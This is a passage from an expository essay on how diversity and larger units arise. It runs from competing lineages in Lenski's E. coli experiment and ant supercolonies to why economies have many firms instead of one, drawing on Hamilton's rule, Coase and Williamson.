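L and S took thousands of generations to separate. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, looked for an earlier sign of the same process, in which a mutation helps its carrier less as it spreads. They chose five beneficial mutations that were common in the first few thousand generations of Lenski's experiment and put them into the ancestor, singly and in every pair, to make 15 mutants. Each mutant competed against the ancestor, and each double mutant also competed against its two single mutants, for 35 pairings in total. In every pairing, the mutant's starting share was about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent.

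They measured a mutant's advantage over one daily cycle as

s = ln(f₁/(1 − f₁)) − ln(f₀/(1 − f₀))

where f₀ is its share at the start and f₁ its share at the end. If the advantage were a fixed property of the mutation, s would be the same at all four starting shares. It varied with the starting share in about 80 per cent of the pairings. In about 75 per cent it fell as the mutant became more common, and in two pairings it rose.

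Ascensao and colleagues attribute much of the decline in the mutant's advantage to the food running out sooner as the mutant spreads. Suppose the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 per hour and the mutant at 1.1, and the population multiplies a hundredfold before it exhausts the glucose. The glucose lasts ln(100)/1, or 4.6 hours, if nearly all the cells are ancestors, and ln(100)/1.1, or 4.2 hours, if nearly all are mutants. The mutant's advantage, s, is the difference in growth rates multiplied by this time, so it is 0.46 when the mutant is rare and 0.42 when it is common. The ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by 58 per cent a day in the first case and 52 per cent in the second.

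The mutant still wins in both cases. Running out of food sooner can shrink an advantage but can't turn it into a disadvantage, so this mechanism can't produce coexistence. The advantage did change sign in two of the 35 pairings, and those pairs could in principle coexist, but Ascensao and colleagues conclude that some other interaction must have caused the change. In their simulations, the effects they measured typically delayed a mutant's takeover by hundreds of generations. The delay gives the losing type more time to acquire a mutation that opens a niche, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

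### Where diversity fails to appear or last

In 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a single ancestor in the same broth, with and without shaking. In the still tubes, oxygen was plentiful only near the surface, and within days new types evolved that lived in different parts of the tube, including one that formed a mat at the top. In the shaken tubes, the population did not diversify. Diversity can still evolve in a shaken flask, as it did in Lenski's experiment, but the competitors there divide the food and the hours of the day instead of the space.

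*Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports no coexisting lineages in any of the bacteria tested over about 3,000 generations in well-mixed flasks. This is weak evidence against eventual coexistence, because new lineages in Lenski's experiment took much longer to emerge, about 16,000 generations on average. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* is harder to dismiss. It questions whether stable coexistence is as general as Lenski's populations suggest. Even in Lenski's experiment, three of the twelve populations showed no lasting coexistence.

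Coexistence can also break down. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) tracked 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population. Two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations because each had an advantage when rare, until one accumulated enough beneficial mutations to eliminate the other. In terms of Chesson's inequality, the fitness ratio had moved outside the range in which the niche difference allowed coexistence.

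### The population that learned to eat citrate

The most dramatic change in the experiment gave one lineage a food that no competitor could use. The liquid contains 13 times as much citrate as glucose by weight. Citrate helps the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on it when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population produced cells that could use it weakly, and by generation 33,000 some of their descendants used it well. The population grew several-fold, and the citrate users displaced much of its earlier diversity. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability.

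One lineage that could not use citrate survived. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) found in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that by generation 34,000 it had evolved to live partly on the citrate users' by-products. The protein that brings citrate into the cell sends another molecule out in exchange, usually succinate, fumarate or malate, and the lineage could eat all three. When citrate users were present, its cells from that generation grew 14 per cent faster than its cells from a thousand generations earlier, but without citrate users they grew 6 per cent slower. The lineage had adapted to living alongside a much more numerous competitor and had become somewhat worse at living on glucose alone.

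The two lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, and then the non-citrate lineage died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that the citrate users had evolved a way to drive it extinct. If so, replays started from samples frozen shortly before the extinction should have ended the same way. They ran 20 replays from generation 43,500 and 20 from generation 40,000, each for 500 generations, and the non-citrate lineage survived in all 40.

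They also added non-citrate cells back to citrate users sampled after the extinction. When they started with a few thousand non-citrate cells per millilitre, the number grew to about 4 million within a week, and when they started with 30 million, it fell to about the same level. The lineage could therefore still recover from low numbers at the time it died out. An unlucky transfer could not have removed it either, because each flask held more than 10 million of its cells. Turner and colleagues infer that a rare accident killed it, perhaps soap residue in a flask, and that its smaller numbers made it more vulnerable than the citrate users.

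By generation 50,000, some of the citrate users had begun to use the resources that the lost non-citrate lineage had lived on. When the researchers added the old non-citrate cells to the whole population from that generation, the cells still established themselves, but at only about a tenth of their former density.

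## When do separate organisms become parts of one larger agent?

The lineages in Lenski's flasks remained separate competitors even when one lived on another's waste, because each still reproduced on its own. A few times in the history of life, competitors have fused into a larger unit and lost the ability to reproduce alone. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into genomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies in which most members never breed. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named these steps the major evolutionary transitions.

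In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count a group as a new individual if its members can reproduce only as part of the group and have so little conflict that the group acts as if it had a single purpose. Many cooperative groups meet only one of these conditions or neither.

| Group | Members need the group to reproduce | Negligible conflict inside |
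|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* (stingless bee) colony | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds (single cells that gather when conditions are harsh) | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No |

The last row is disputed. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included the step from primate to human societies in their own list.

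### When helping pays

A cell or insect that gives up its own reproduction to help others seems bound to lose out to those that don't. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 when such help can spread by natural selection:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for individuals no more genetically alike than random members of the population.

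Suppose an organism that helps another has 10 fewer offspring, and the recipient has 11 more. Between clones, relatedness times benefit (rb) is 11, so helping spreads. Between full siblings, rb is only 5.5, and helping would spread only if it gave the recipient more than 20 extra offspring.

Insect workers usually face a different choice, between raising their own young and raising their mother's. If the mother has mated with only one male, her young are the worker's full siblings, and the worker is on average as closely related to them as to her own offspring. Raising 11 siblings instead of 10 offspring therefore passes on more copies of her genes, just as it would between clones. If the mother mates with many males, most of her young are the worker's half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and the worker would again need to raise more than 20 to do better than raising 10 offspring.

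According to West and colleagues, bodies and insect colonies that meet both of their conditions have evolved only from clones or from families with lifelong monogamy. They argue that a larger benefit can't make up for lower relatedness because, even if it makes helping worthwhile, the members will still have different interests in who reproduces and how much.

### Starting again from one cell

A body that grows from a single cell begins as a clone, but mutations arise as it grows. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple organism carry a mutation that makes them divide faster at the expense of the rest. If each offspring starts as a clump of ten cells drawn at random, about 65 per cent of the clumps contain at least one mutant, nearly always beside normal cells that it can exploit. If each offspring starts from one cell, a tenth of the offspring are made entirely of mutant cells and the rest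 have none. The all-mutant bodies have no normal cells to exploit, so they compete poorly with the others, and the mutation tends to disappear.

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species to test the importance of relatedness. In 149, new cells stay with their parent cell, which produces a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather into a group, so unrelated cells may join. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had evolved a life cycle they could complete only as a multicellular body, but none of the five aggregating lineages had. If the way groups form made no difference, all nine cases would fall among the clonal lineages less than 1 per cent of the time.

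Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which help the group but never reproduce. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells, and among species with sterile cells, the proportion of cells that were sterile was about three times as high in clonal species. But the differences in group size and in the proportion of sterile cells were not statistically significant, partly because multicellular life has evolved so few times.

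A comparison of this kind can't prove that relatedness caused the differences, but experiments support the idea. Fisher and colleagues cite one in which a slime mould kept at low relatedness lost its ability to form cooperative fruiting bodies. Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, selected yeast for larger size and obtained clonal clusters, which then joined with other clusters. The combined groups outperformed solitary clusters, but joining together also let in fast-growing single cells that benefited from the group's size without contributing to it.

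### Specialists that cannot leave

Once a group has formed, its members may divide the work. Suppose two cells share two tasks, each cell has one unit of effort, and its output on a task equals the square of the effort it puts in. A cell that splits its effort equally produces a quarter of a unit of each output, so two generalists together produce half a unit of each. Two specialists produce a full unit of each. If output instead equals the square root of effort, the generalists produce 1.41 units of each, more than the specialists do. Specialising also pays when two tasks interfere with each other. In some cyanobacteria, certain cells only fix nitrogen, because oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the enzyme they need.

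Specialists can lose the ability to do anything else. Some termite queens can't reproduce without workers' help, and the workers can't reproduce at all, which makes the colony harder to break up. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with several queens, or with queens that mate many times, appeared only after insect colonies had become integrated under strict monogamy. A sterile worker can't leave and found a colony, so natural selection can keep her working even for less closely related young. High relatedness therefore seems to matter more for forming the larger unit than for maintaining it.

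Unrelated partners can become parts of one organism if they are passed to the next generation together. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now pass to new hosts only when their host reproduces, so they gain most by helping it. Bacteria in the roots of beans and peas can move between plants, so their interests are less closely tied to those of their host. The plants give more resources to the more helpful bacteria, but each partner can still reproduce without the other.

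### Policing and its failures

Honeybees show how a group can suppress competition when its members' interests diverge. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can produce sons without mating. Her relatedness is 1/2 to her own sons and 1/4 to the queen's. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons would be 3/8, and she would gain more from them than from the queen's sons. But honeybee queens mate with many males, and with ten fathers contributing equally, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15. Workers therefore benefit from destroying one another's eggs, and they destroy so many that a worker gains little by laying. West and colleagues think such policing played only a small part in most transitions within a species, because clones and monogamous families had little competition to suppress.

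Bodies must also police their own cells, because mutations keep producing cells that differ from the rest. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer as a breakdown of cooperation, in which mutant cells multiply and harm the body. Complex bodies have evolved independently at least seven times, so ways of suppressing such cells must also have evolved repeatedly. Since a new animal starts from a fertilised egg, a tumour normally dies with its host. One rare exception is a cancer that spreads between dogs during mating and has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years.

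Genes can also spread at the expense of the body that carries them. In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. Some mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which can free resources for seeds. That helps the mitochondrial genes but can harm the genes in the cell's nucleus, which spread through both seeds and pollen. Fusion into one organism reduces such conflicts but does not eliminate them.

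### The ants that stopped fighting their neighbours

The Argentine ant has formed enormous societies whose members are hardly related to each other. It spread from South America in the late nineteenth century, mostly by ship. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected ants from 33 sites along 6,000 kilometres of southern European coast and put pairs of workers together for ten minutes. The nests formed two supercolonies, one spanning 30 of the sites and the other spanning three. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were, but when workers from different supercolonies met, at least one died in 98 per cent of trials. Ants that hatched in the laboratory behaved the same way, which suggests that they recognise each other by inherited scents.

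Argentine ant nests that don't fight their neighbours can raise more workers, and the extra workers help them take food and nest sites from other species. *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* cites falls of more than 90 per cent in the abundance of native ants in invaded areas.

Supercolonies still fight each other. Millions of ants die each year along their borders, according to *Genetic divergence and aggressiveness within a supercolony of the invasive ant* (Sanmartín-Villar, Cruz da Silva and colleagues). Supercolonies also don't appear to interbreed. *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) cites a genetic study of 332 ants from a border in Europe that found no hybrids, though some opposing nests were less than 30 metres apart.

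A supercolony is less unified than a body. Nests at opposite ends of the European coast don't fight, but they don't work together either. Helanterä (2022), in *Supercolonies of ants*, finds no clear organisation above local groups of nests, and Sanmartín-Villar and colleagues note no evidence that workers or food move between distant nests.

### How long the peace lasts

Hamilton's rule suggests that such a society should eventually break down. If relatedness (r) is zero, workers pass on none of their genes by helping, so a mutation that makes larvae develop into queens instead of workers should spread.

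In Argentina, competition between supercolonies may keep selfish mutants from taking over. Pedersen and colleagues found that nestmates were effectively unrelated there too, but the supercolonies were only 25 to 500 metres wide and had many rivals nearby. A supercolony that filled with selfish mutants would have fewer workers and could lose its territory to a neighbour. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on whom the ants compete with. Two nestmates may be no more genetically alike than any other pair in their supercolony, but much more alike than either is to ants in a neighbouring one. The giant supercolonies abroad have few borders for their size, so most nests compete only with others in the same supercolony. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expect the giant supercolonies to be unstable over evolutionary time.

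The ant family tree gives some support to this view. *Societies Drifting Apart?* reports that no supercolony-forming ant species has a closest relative that also forms supercolonies. If supercolonies lasted long enough for one of these species to split into two, we would expect to find such pairs. Supercolonies don't all face the same risk, though, because workers within a yellow crazy ant supercolony are closely related.

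The main European supercolony may already be dividing. Sanmartín-Villar and colleagues found two genetic groups within it in Galicia, in north-western Spain. Workers from different Galician nests killed each other in autumn but did not fight in spring. *¿Se fragmenta la supercolonia?* (Fraga-Cimadevila, Cordero-Rivera and Sanmartín-Villar, 2025) reports mortality of up to 64 per cent when workers from islands off the same coast met workers from the nearest mainland nests. These studies cover only a few nests in one region, and the island ants seldom died when they met ants from more distant mainland nests. Giraud and colleagues may have missed seasonal fighting because they collected their ants in spring, but they also saw none when they repeated their tests in the laboratory six months later.

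Some Argentine ant populations have collapsed within decades. At 150 sites in New Zealand, researchers found that 40 per cent of the populations had disappeared after surviving for roughly 10 to 18 years, and many others had shrunk to one or two nests. The cause is uncertain. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* suggests that the ants may have used up their prey. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* reports that the researchers suspected a disease, to which such genetically similar ants would be especially vulnerable. But *Different bacterial and viral pathogens trigger distinct immune responses* notes that biologists often blame disease for the decline of invasive species without direct evidence. The collapses happened too quickly to be good evidence that selfish mutants had slowly spread.

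### What limits the size of the larger unit

Separate organisms become parts of one larger organism when they can gain only by reproducing together and something, such as policing or a single-cell stage in the life cycle, prevents them from gaining at one another's expense. Meeting these conditions doesn't remove the limits on the larger organism's growth.

A larger agent has to supply its parts. Oxygen takes about four minutes to travel a millimetre through still water by random molecular motion but about a month to travel ten centimetres, so a large animal can't live without a heart and blood vessels. Argentine ants avoid this limit because their distant nests don't supply each other, which is also why their supercolonies are not much like bodies.

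Contact and genetic similarity among a group's members make disease more dangerous. *The Association between Virus Prevalence and Intercolonial Aggression Levels* cites experiments on the invasive garden ant, in which frequent contact between nests made supercolonies more susceptible to fungal infection. If the members are also genetically alike, a pathogen that can infect one can probably infect the rest.

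Cheats also have more chances to arise in a larger unit. Large, long-lived animals have more cells that could become cancerous, yet they don't get proportionately more cancer, which suggests that stronger defences evolved along with their size.

Competition between the larger units helps keep each one united. Selfish mutations disappear partly because bodies made of mutant cells lose to healthy bodies. Perhaps they also disappear partly because supercolonies full of selfish ants lose territory to their neighbours. A supercolony that eliminated every rival would therefore remove one of the pressures that keep its members cooperating.

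## Why do economies have many specialised firms instead of one?

A modern economy contains thousands of occupations and millions of firms. The two facts need separate explanations, because one giant firm could employ people in every occupation, much as one body contains many types of cell. Economists explain the variety of occupations by the gains from specialising, and the number of firms mainly by the costs of running a large organisation.

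### Why people specialise

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory in which ten workers, each doing only a few of the steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that an untrained person working alone could make 20. Smith attributed the difference to practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines that people invent when they concentrate on one job.

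People can produce more by specialising even when they are all equally talented, because a skill takes the same time to learn however much they use it. Suppose each of two trades takes 400 hours a year to learn and keep up, and everyone works 2,000 hours. A person who practises both trades has 1,200 hours left for productive work, while a specialist has 1,600. Two specialists therefore supply a third more productive hours than two generalists. So identical people can end up in different trades, much as the bacteria in Lenski's flasks came to live in different ways.

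But a specialist needs enough customers. If a village needs only 500 hours of carpentry a year, its carpenter must do other work too. Smith concluded that the size of the market limits the division of labour. When the market is very small, he wrote, nobody has a reason to do one job full-time (quoted in MIT's *Organizational Structure and Market Structure*, 2018).

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more tightly than the size of the market does. A city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, so it has enough patients for each to concentrate on a single disease instead. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the child's care.

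In a simple version of their model, net output per worker is

y = K·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here n is the number of specialists in a team, K rises with their general knowledge, and λ measures how costly they are to coordinate. The exponent β is larger than θ, so coordination costs eventually outgrow the gains from specialising. With θ = 1/2, β = 1, K = 10 and λ = 1, the best team has 25 members, who each produce 25 units. Halving λ raises the best team size to 100 and each member's output to 50 units. Doubling K instead also raises the best team size to 100, but raises each member's output to 100 units.

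Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialisation has grown with knowledge. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy were writing. They concede that many of their examples also fit Smith's explanation, which is based on market size. For example, cities may have more specialists because they are larger markets, or because people who live close together are easier to coordinate.

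Their teams can also extend across firms. For example, a company that makes doors for General Motors is on the team that produces the cars. The model therefore gives a limit on how finely people divide their work, but doesn't determine how many firms they form.

### Trading with a weaker producer

A producer that is worse at everything can still have something to sell, as David Ricardo showed in 1817. Suppose workshop A can make 48 tables or 96 chairs in a month, and workshop B can make 8 tables or 48 chairs. A is better at both, but it gives up half a table for every chair it makes, while B gives up only a sixth of a table. B therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in chairs.

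If each workshop divides its time equally, they make 28 tables and 72 chairs between them. If B makes only chairs and A spends two-thirds of its time on tables, they make 32 tables and 80 chairs. A can then trade B five tables for 20 chairs, which leaves both with more of each good than they had alone.

| Workshop | Makes alone | Makes when specialised | Has after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 tables, 48 chairs | 32 tables, 32 chairs | 27 tables, 52 chairs |
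| B | 4 tables, 24 chairs | 48 chairs | 5 tables, 28 chairs |

This argument depends on A being unable to expand into B's building. If a table trades for four chairs, A's output is worth up to 192 chairs a month and B's is worth 48. If A could open a second, equally good workshop in B's building, it could pay a rent of 60 chairs a month, which is more than B's entire output. Comparative advantage gives the weaker producer a use for its time, but it doesn't protect that producer's access to scarce resources.

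Specialisation also works under common ownership, since one owner could buy two specialised workshops and order the same division of tasks. The largest firm can divide its work most finely, so the economist George Stigler asked why specialisation doesn't produce a monopoly in every industry. According to Fontenay and Hogendorn, he concluded that some of a firm's processes always become more expensive as it grows.

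### The margin between firm and market

Ronald Coase looked for those rising costs in management. In *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), he asked why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using prices has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate a contract for each purchase, and specify in advance what they will need. An employment contract replaces many of these bargains with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

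Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He proposed that as a firm grows, each additional transaction eventually becomes more expensive to organise internally, and managers make more mistakes about where to use the firm's resources. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Suppose a market transaction costs 10, and organising the nth transaction inside a firm costs 2 + 0.02n. The firm grows until it handles 400 transactions, when the two costs are equal. If better management methods halve its internal costs, it grows to 900. If an invention such as the telephone halves both internal and market costs, the firm stays at 400. Coase noted in a footnote that cheaper communication makes firms smaller if it reduces the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising transactions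 inside the firm.

The argument depends on internal costs rising. If some transactions were always cheaper in the market, one firm could still organise everything else. Coase's rule also risks being true by definition. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, describes this line of reasoning as having begun with a tautology. The rule predicts little until we know why internal costs rise.

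### What managers don't know and workers don't want

One reason is that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and is hard to centralise. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes this point against central planning of a whole economy, not against large firms. Someone knows that a machine is idle this week, or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics sent to a central office leave out such details, because compiling them means treating different things as if they were alike.

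Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users economise or switch to substitutes. Most of them don't need to know why tin has become scarce.

A large firm can imitate some of this by letting local managers decide and by charging departments for what they use. Hayek's argument therefore supports decentralised decisions more directly than separate owners. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers an argument from the economist Ludwig von Mises that does lead to separate owners. If one firm owned every producer and user of a component, nobody would trade it, so the firm would have no market price to judge its worth by. That argument rules out a single firm for the whole economy but allows very large firms as long as outside markets remain.

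Even well-informed local managers may not do what the owners want. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which someone loses out because the person acting for them has different aims or better information. Suppose a worker would want at least $10 to make an extra effort that adds $100 to profit. If five people share the profit equally, the worker gains $20 and makes the effort, but if 50 share it, the worker gains only $2 and doesn't. The firm can supervise its workers instead, but supervisors cost money and may slack off too.

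Conflicts between managers and owners can make a firm larger even as they make it less efficient. *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale* (Canbäck, 1997) cites Michael Jensen's argument that managers like to run larger firms even when growth lowers profits.

### Why a merged firm can't copy its parts

Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asks why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, describes a hypothetical firm that buys many smaller ones and promises to interfere only when that would produce a net gain. Each part should then do at least as well as it did alone, and the firm could keep buying. As Foss (2006) notes in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, Williamson argued that if this were possible, a single firm would organise all economic activity.

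Williamson argues that the owners can't make the promise credible. Suppose a chain buys a bakery and promises its former owner that she can run it as before and keep its profits as a bonus. She no longer owns the ovens, so she gains by overworking them and skimping on repairs. The chain decides how much to charge her for flour and head-office services, so it can raise those charges after a good year to reduce her bonus. If she expects this, she has less reason to work hard. The chain could inspect the ovens and pay her a fixed salary instead, but that would be interfering, and it would remove the incentives that made the bakery successful.

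Firms have found partial solutions. In a franchise, local owners keep most of the profits and follow the parent company's rules under a contract that courts can enforce. McDonald's had more than 18,000 franchised restaurants at the end of 1999, according to Canbäck. Large companies also create divisions with their own managers and accounts, which frees senior executives from daily operations. The limit Williamson describes is therefore weaker when contracts, reputation and good accounting make a firm's promises more believable.

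### Orders that pass through layers

A large firm would lose efficiency even if everyone in it had the same aims, because managers can supervise only so many people and messages change as they pass between levels. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes an experiment that influenced Williamson's 1967 model of this loss. Eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the final drawing was recognisably a cat.

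In Williamson's model, each level of a firm carries out a fraction α of what the level above intends. With n levels, the lowest therefore carries out α^(n−1) of what the top intends. If every manager has ten subordinates, a firm with a million front-line workers has seven levels. If α is 90 per cent, those workers carry out only 53 per cent of what the top intends.

That loss limits the firm's size only if it makes growth unprofitable. Adding a level multiplies the workforce by ten and useful output by nine, so total output still rises. Suppose perfectly directed work is worth 100 per front-line worker, and wages, including managers' pay, are 60.

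| Hand-offs | Front-line workers | Intent that survives | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 12,900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 56,100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −95,100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | −6.9 million |

The most profitable firm has 10,000 front-line workers. A hundred such firms would together earn 5.6 million, while a single firm with all one million workers would lose 6.9 million. But the result is extremely sensitive to α, the share of the intent that survives each hand-off. If α is 95 per cent, the most profitable firm has nine hand-offs and a billion front-line workers.

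The model may also exaggerate how quickly errors build up. A manager who sets a sales target can check the result without passing detailed instructions through every level. Canbäck cites a 2001 model by Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein in which long hierarchies lose no control if contracts meet strict conditions. It is unclear whether real firms meet them.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. In their simulation, the quality of communication varies over time, and every organisation's leaders eventually know too little to diagnose what is wrong. They argue that this happens even in a stable environment and without a hierarchy. But an eventual breakdown is weak evidence about firm size unless larger firms break down sooner or the breakdown comes quickly enough to matter.

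### How successful firms decline

These costs can stop a firm from growing, but they don't explain why leading firms often lose their position. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen argued that good management can be the cause. A leading firm serves its most profitable customers and improves the products they want. A newcomer sells something cheaper and worse to customers the leader doesn't value. By the time the newcomer's product is good enough for the leader's customers, the newcomer has the experience and lower costs it needs to win those customers.

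The leader may see the threat and still have little reason to respond. For a firm with $10 billion in sales, a new market worth $50 million offers growth of only 0.5 per cent, and the firm could earn more by having its best engineers improve existing products. The same market could make a start-up very successful. Shareholders may not want the leader to change course either, since they can also buy shares in the start-up.

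Christensen drew much of his evidence from makers of computer disk drives, and how widely the pattern applies is disputed. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the cases that Christensen and his co-author had presented as examples. Only seven matched all four elements of the theory. Disruption also requires customers or technology to change. It doesn't by itself keep several firms in a market, because one monopoly could replace another.

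Firms can also decay from within as they grow. In a small firm, people do well mainly if the firm does well. In a large firm that seems certain to survive, a manager's career depends more on beating colleagues, claiming credit and controlling a budget. Suppose a manager can divert $1,000 to a personal project at a cost of $3,000 to the firm. The manager bears $300 of that cost if ten people share the firm's profits equally, but only $3 if 1,000 people do. The large firm must then rely almost entirely on the risk of being caught to deter the manager, and such diversions become harder to detect as the firm grows.

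Such behaviour spreads if the people who engage in it win promotion and then protect others like themselves. It may take years to become common, so a firm can grow well beyond the size it can sustain, much as a predator population keeps growing after its prey has begun to decline. A short delay leads to a stable but less efficient firm, while a long one can lead to collapse. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured, and its strength depends on competition. A wasteful firm loses business to its rivals, while a monopoly can survive waste for much longer. Competition between ant colonies may likewise keep selfish queens from taking over.

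### What the data show about size

Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested Williamson's ideas on 784 large American manufacturers. Bureaucracy was more clearly associated with slower growth than with lower profits, while economies of scale were associated with higher profits. These opposing effects may explain why size alone is a poor predictor of a large firm's performance. The test of communication loss, the mechanism in Williamson's model of layers, was inconclusive.

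This is modest evidence for rising management costs. Canbäck had to use rough proxies. For example, he used a firm's age and its executives' years of service to estimate how isolated managers were from reality. Information was missing for many firms, and data from one period can't show that bureaucracy caused the slower growth.

Average costs seem to be roughly constant over a wide range of firm sizes, which allows small and large firms to coexist. They may rise only for the very largest firms, and the size at which they start to rise can change. No American company had a million employees when Canbäck wrote his survey, but Walmart now has about two million.

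Firm sizes are also extremely unequal. Robert Axtell found, using data on all American firms with employees in 1997, that the number of firms above a given size is almost inversely proportional to that size. For every 100 firms with at least 100 employees, about ten have at least 1,000 and one has at least 10,000. Random growth can produce this pattern if firms of all sizes grow at similar average rates and new firms keep replacing those that fail. The pattern therefore gives little support to the idea that firms have a single best size.

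Large firms have become more dominant by some measures but not others. Canbäck reports that the 117 largest American manufacturers accounted for about 45 per cent of their sector in 1931, 1960 and 1994. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann tracked the largest 0.1 per cent of all American corporations, whose share of corporate assets rose from 47 per cent in 1931 to 88 per cent in 2018. The results differ partly because the number of corporations grew, so the top 0.1 per cent now includes many more firms.

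David Autor and colleagues found that concentration within American industries rose between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' average share of sales increased from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail. They attribute this to "superstar" firms, which are more productive than their rivals and gain more customers as buyers find it easier to compare products. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon attribute more of the rise to barriers to entry and weaker enforcement of competition law.

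Others question whether customers have fewer choices. Suppose three towns with equal numbers of customers each have one independent café, and a chain then opens a café in every town. If each café gets half of its town's customers, the largest firm's national share rises from a third to a half, but the largest café's share in each town falls from 100% to 50%. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that national concentration had risen while local concentration had fallen in many American industries. But Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo, using detailed data on what shops sold, found that local concentration in retail had risen too.

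Canbäck's survey cited investors' doubts about large firms as evidence of their limits. The 20 largest companies' share of American stock market value had fallen from 44 per cent in 1964 to 19.5 per cent in 1998. That trend has since reversed. By the end of 2024, ten companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, an index that covers most of the market.

### When one firm does win

Some markets are natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Suppose a town uses 10 million units of water a year, pipes cost $10 million a year to maintain, and each unit costs another $1 to pump and treat. One company can supply the water at $2 a unit. Two companies that each lay pipes everywhere and serve half the customers would have to charge $3.

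Owning one town's pipes doesn't make it cheaper for a company to supply a distant town or run a restaurant, and it would still have all the costs of managing those businesses. Natural monopolies can therefore dominate particular markets without taking over the economy, although unregulated ones can charge their captive customers much more.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can push a market further towards a single firm. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the American market, and by 1907 they operated about half the country's telephones. The Bell company often refused to connect their customers to its network, so some businesses had to pay for two telephones. It later bought many rivals and became a regulated monopoly. Social networks have been easier to displace,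 because people can use several at once. Facebook overtook MySpace within a few years, although MySpace started with far more users.

Standard Oil's dominance is harder to explain by technology alone. By about 1880, the company refined roughly 90 per cent of American oil. Its refineries were efficient, but it also obtained secret discounts from railways and bought out its rivals. Competitors such as Gulf and Texaco, supplied by new oil fields in Texas, later helped erode its lead. But it still had a share of about 65 per cent in 1911, three decades later, when the Supreme Court ordered its division into 34 companies.

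### How much competition depends on law

The United States around 1900 offers a rough test of what firms do when they are free to merge. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited agreements to restrain trade, but until 1904 it was unclear whether it applied to mergers. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 1,800 firms merged into larger ones. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux could trace the market shares of 93 of the resulting companies, and 42 of them controlled at least 70 per cent of their markets. The law may have encouraged these mergers, since firms that could no longer fix prices together could still merge.

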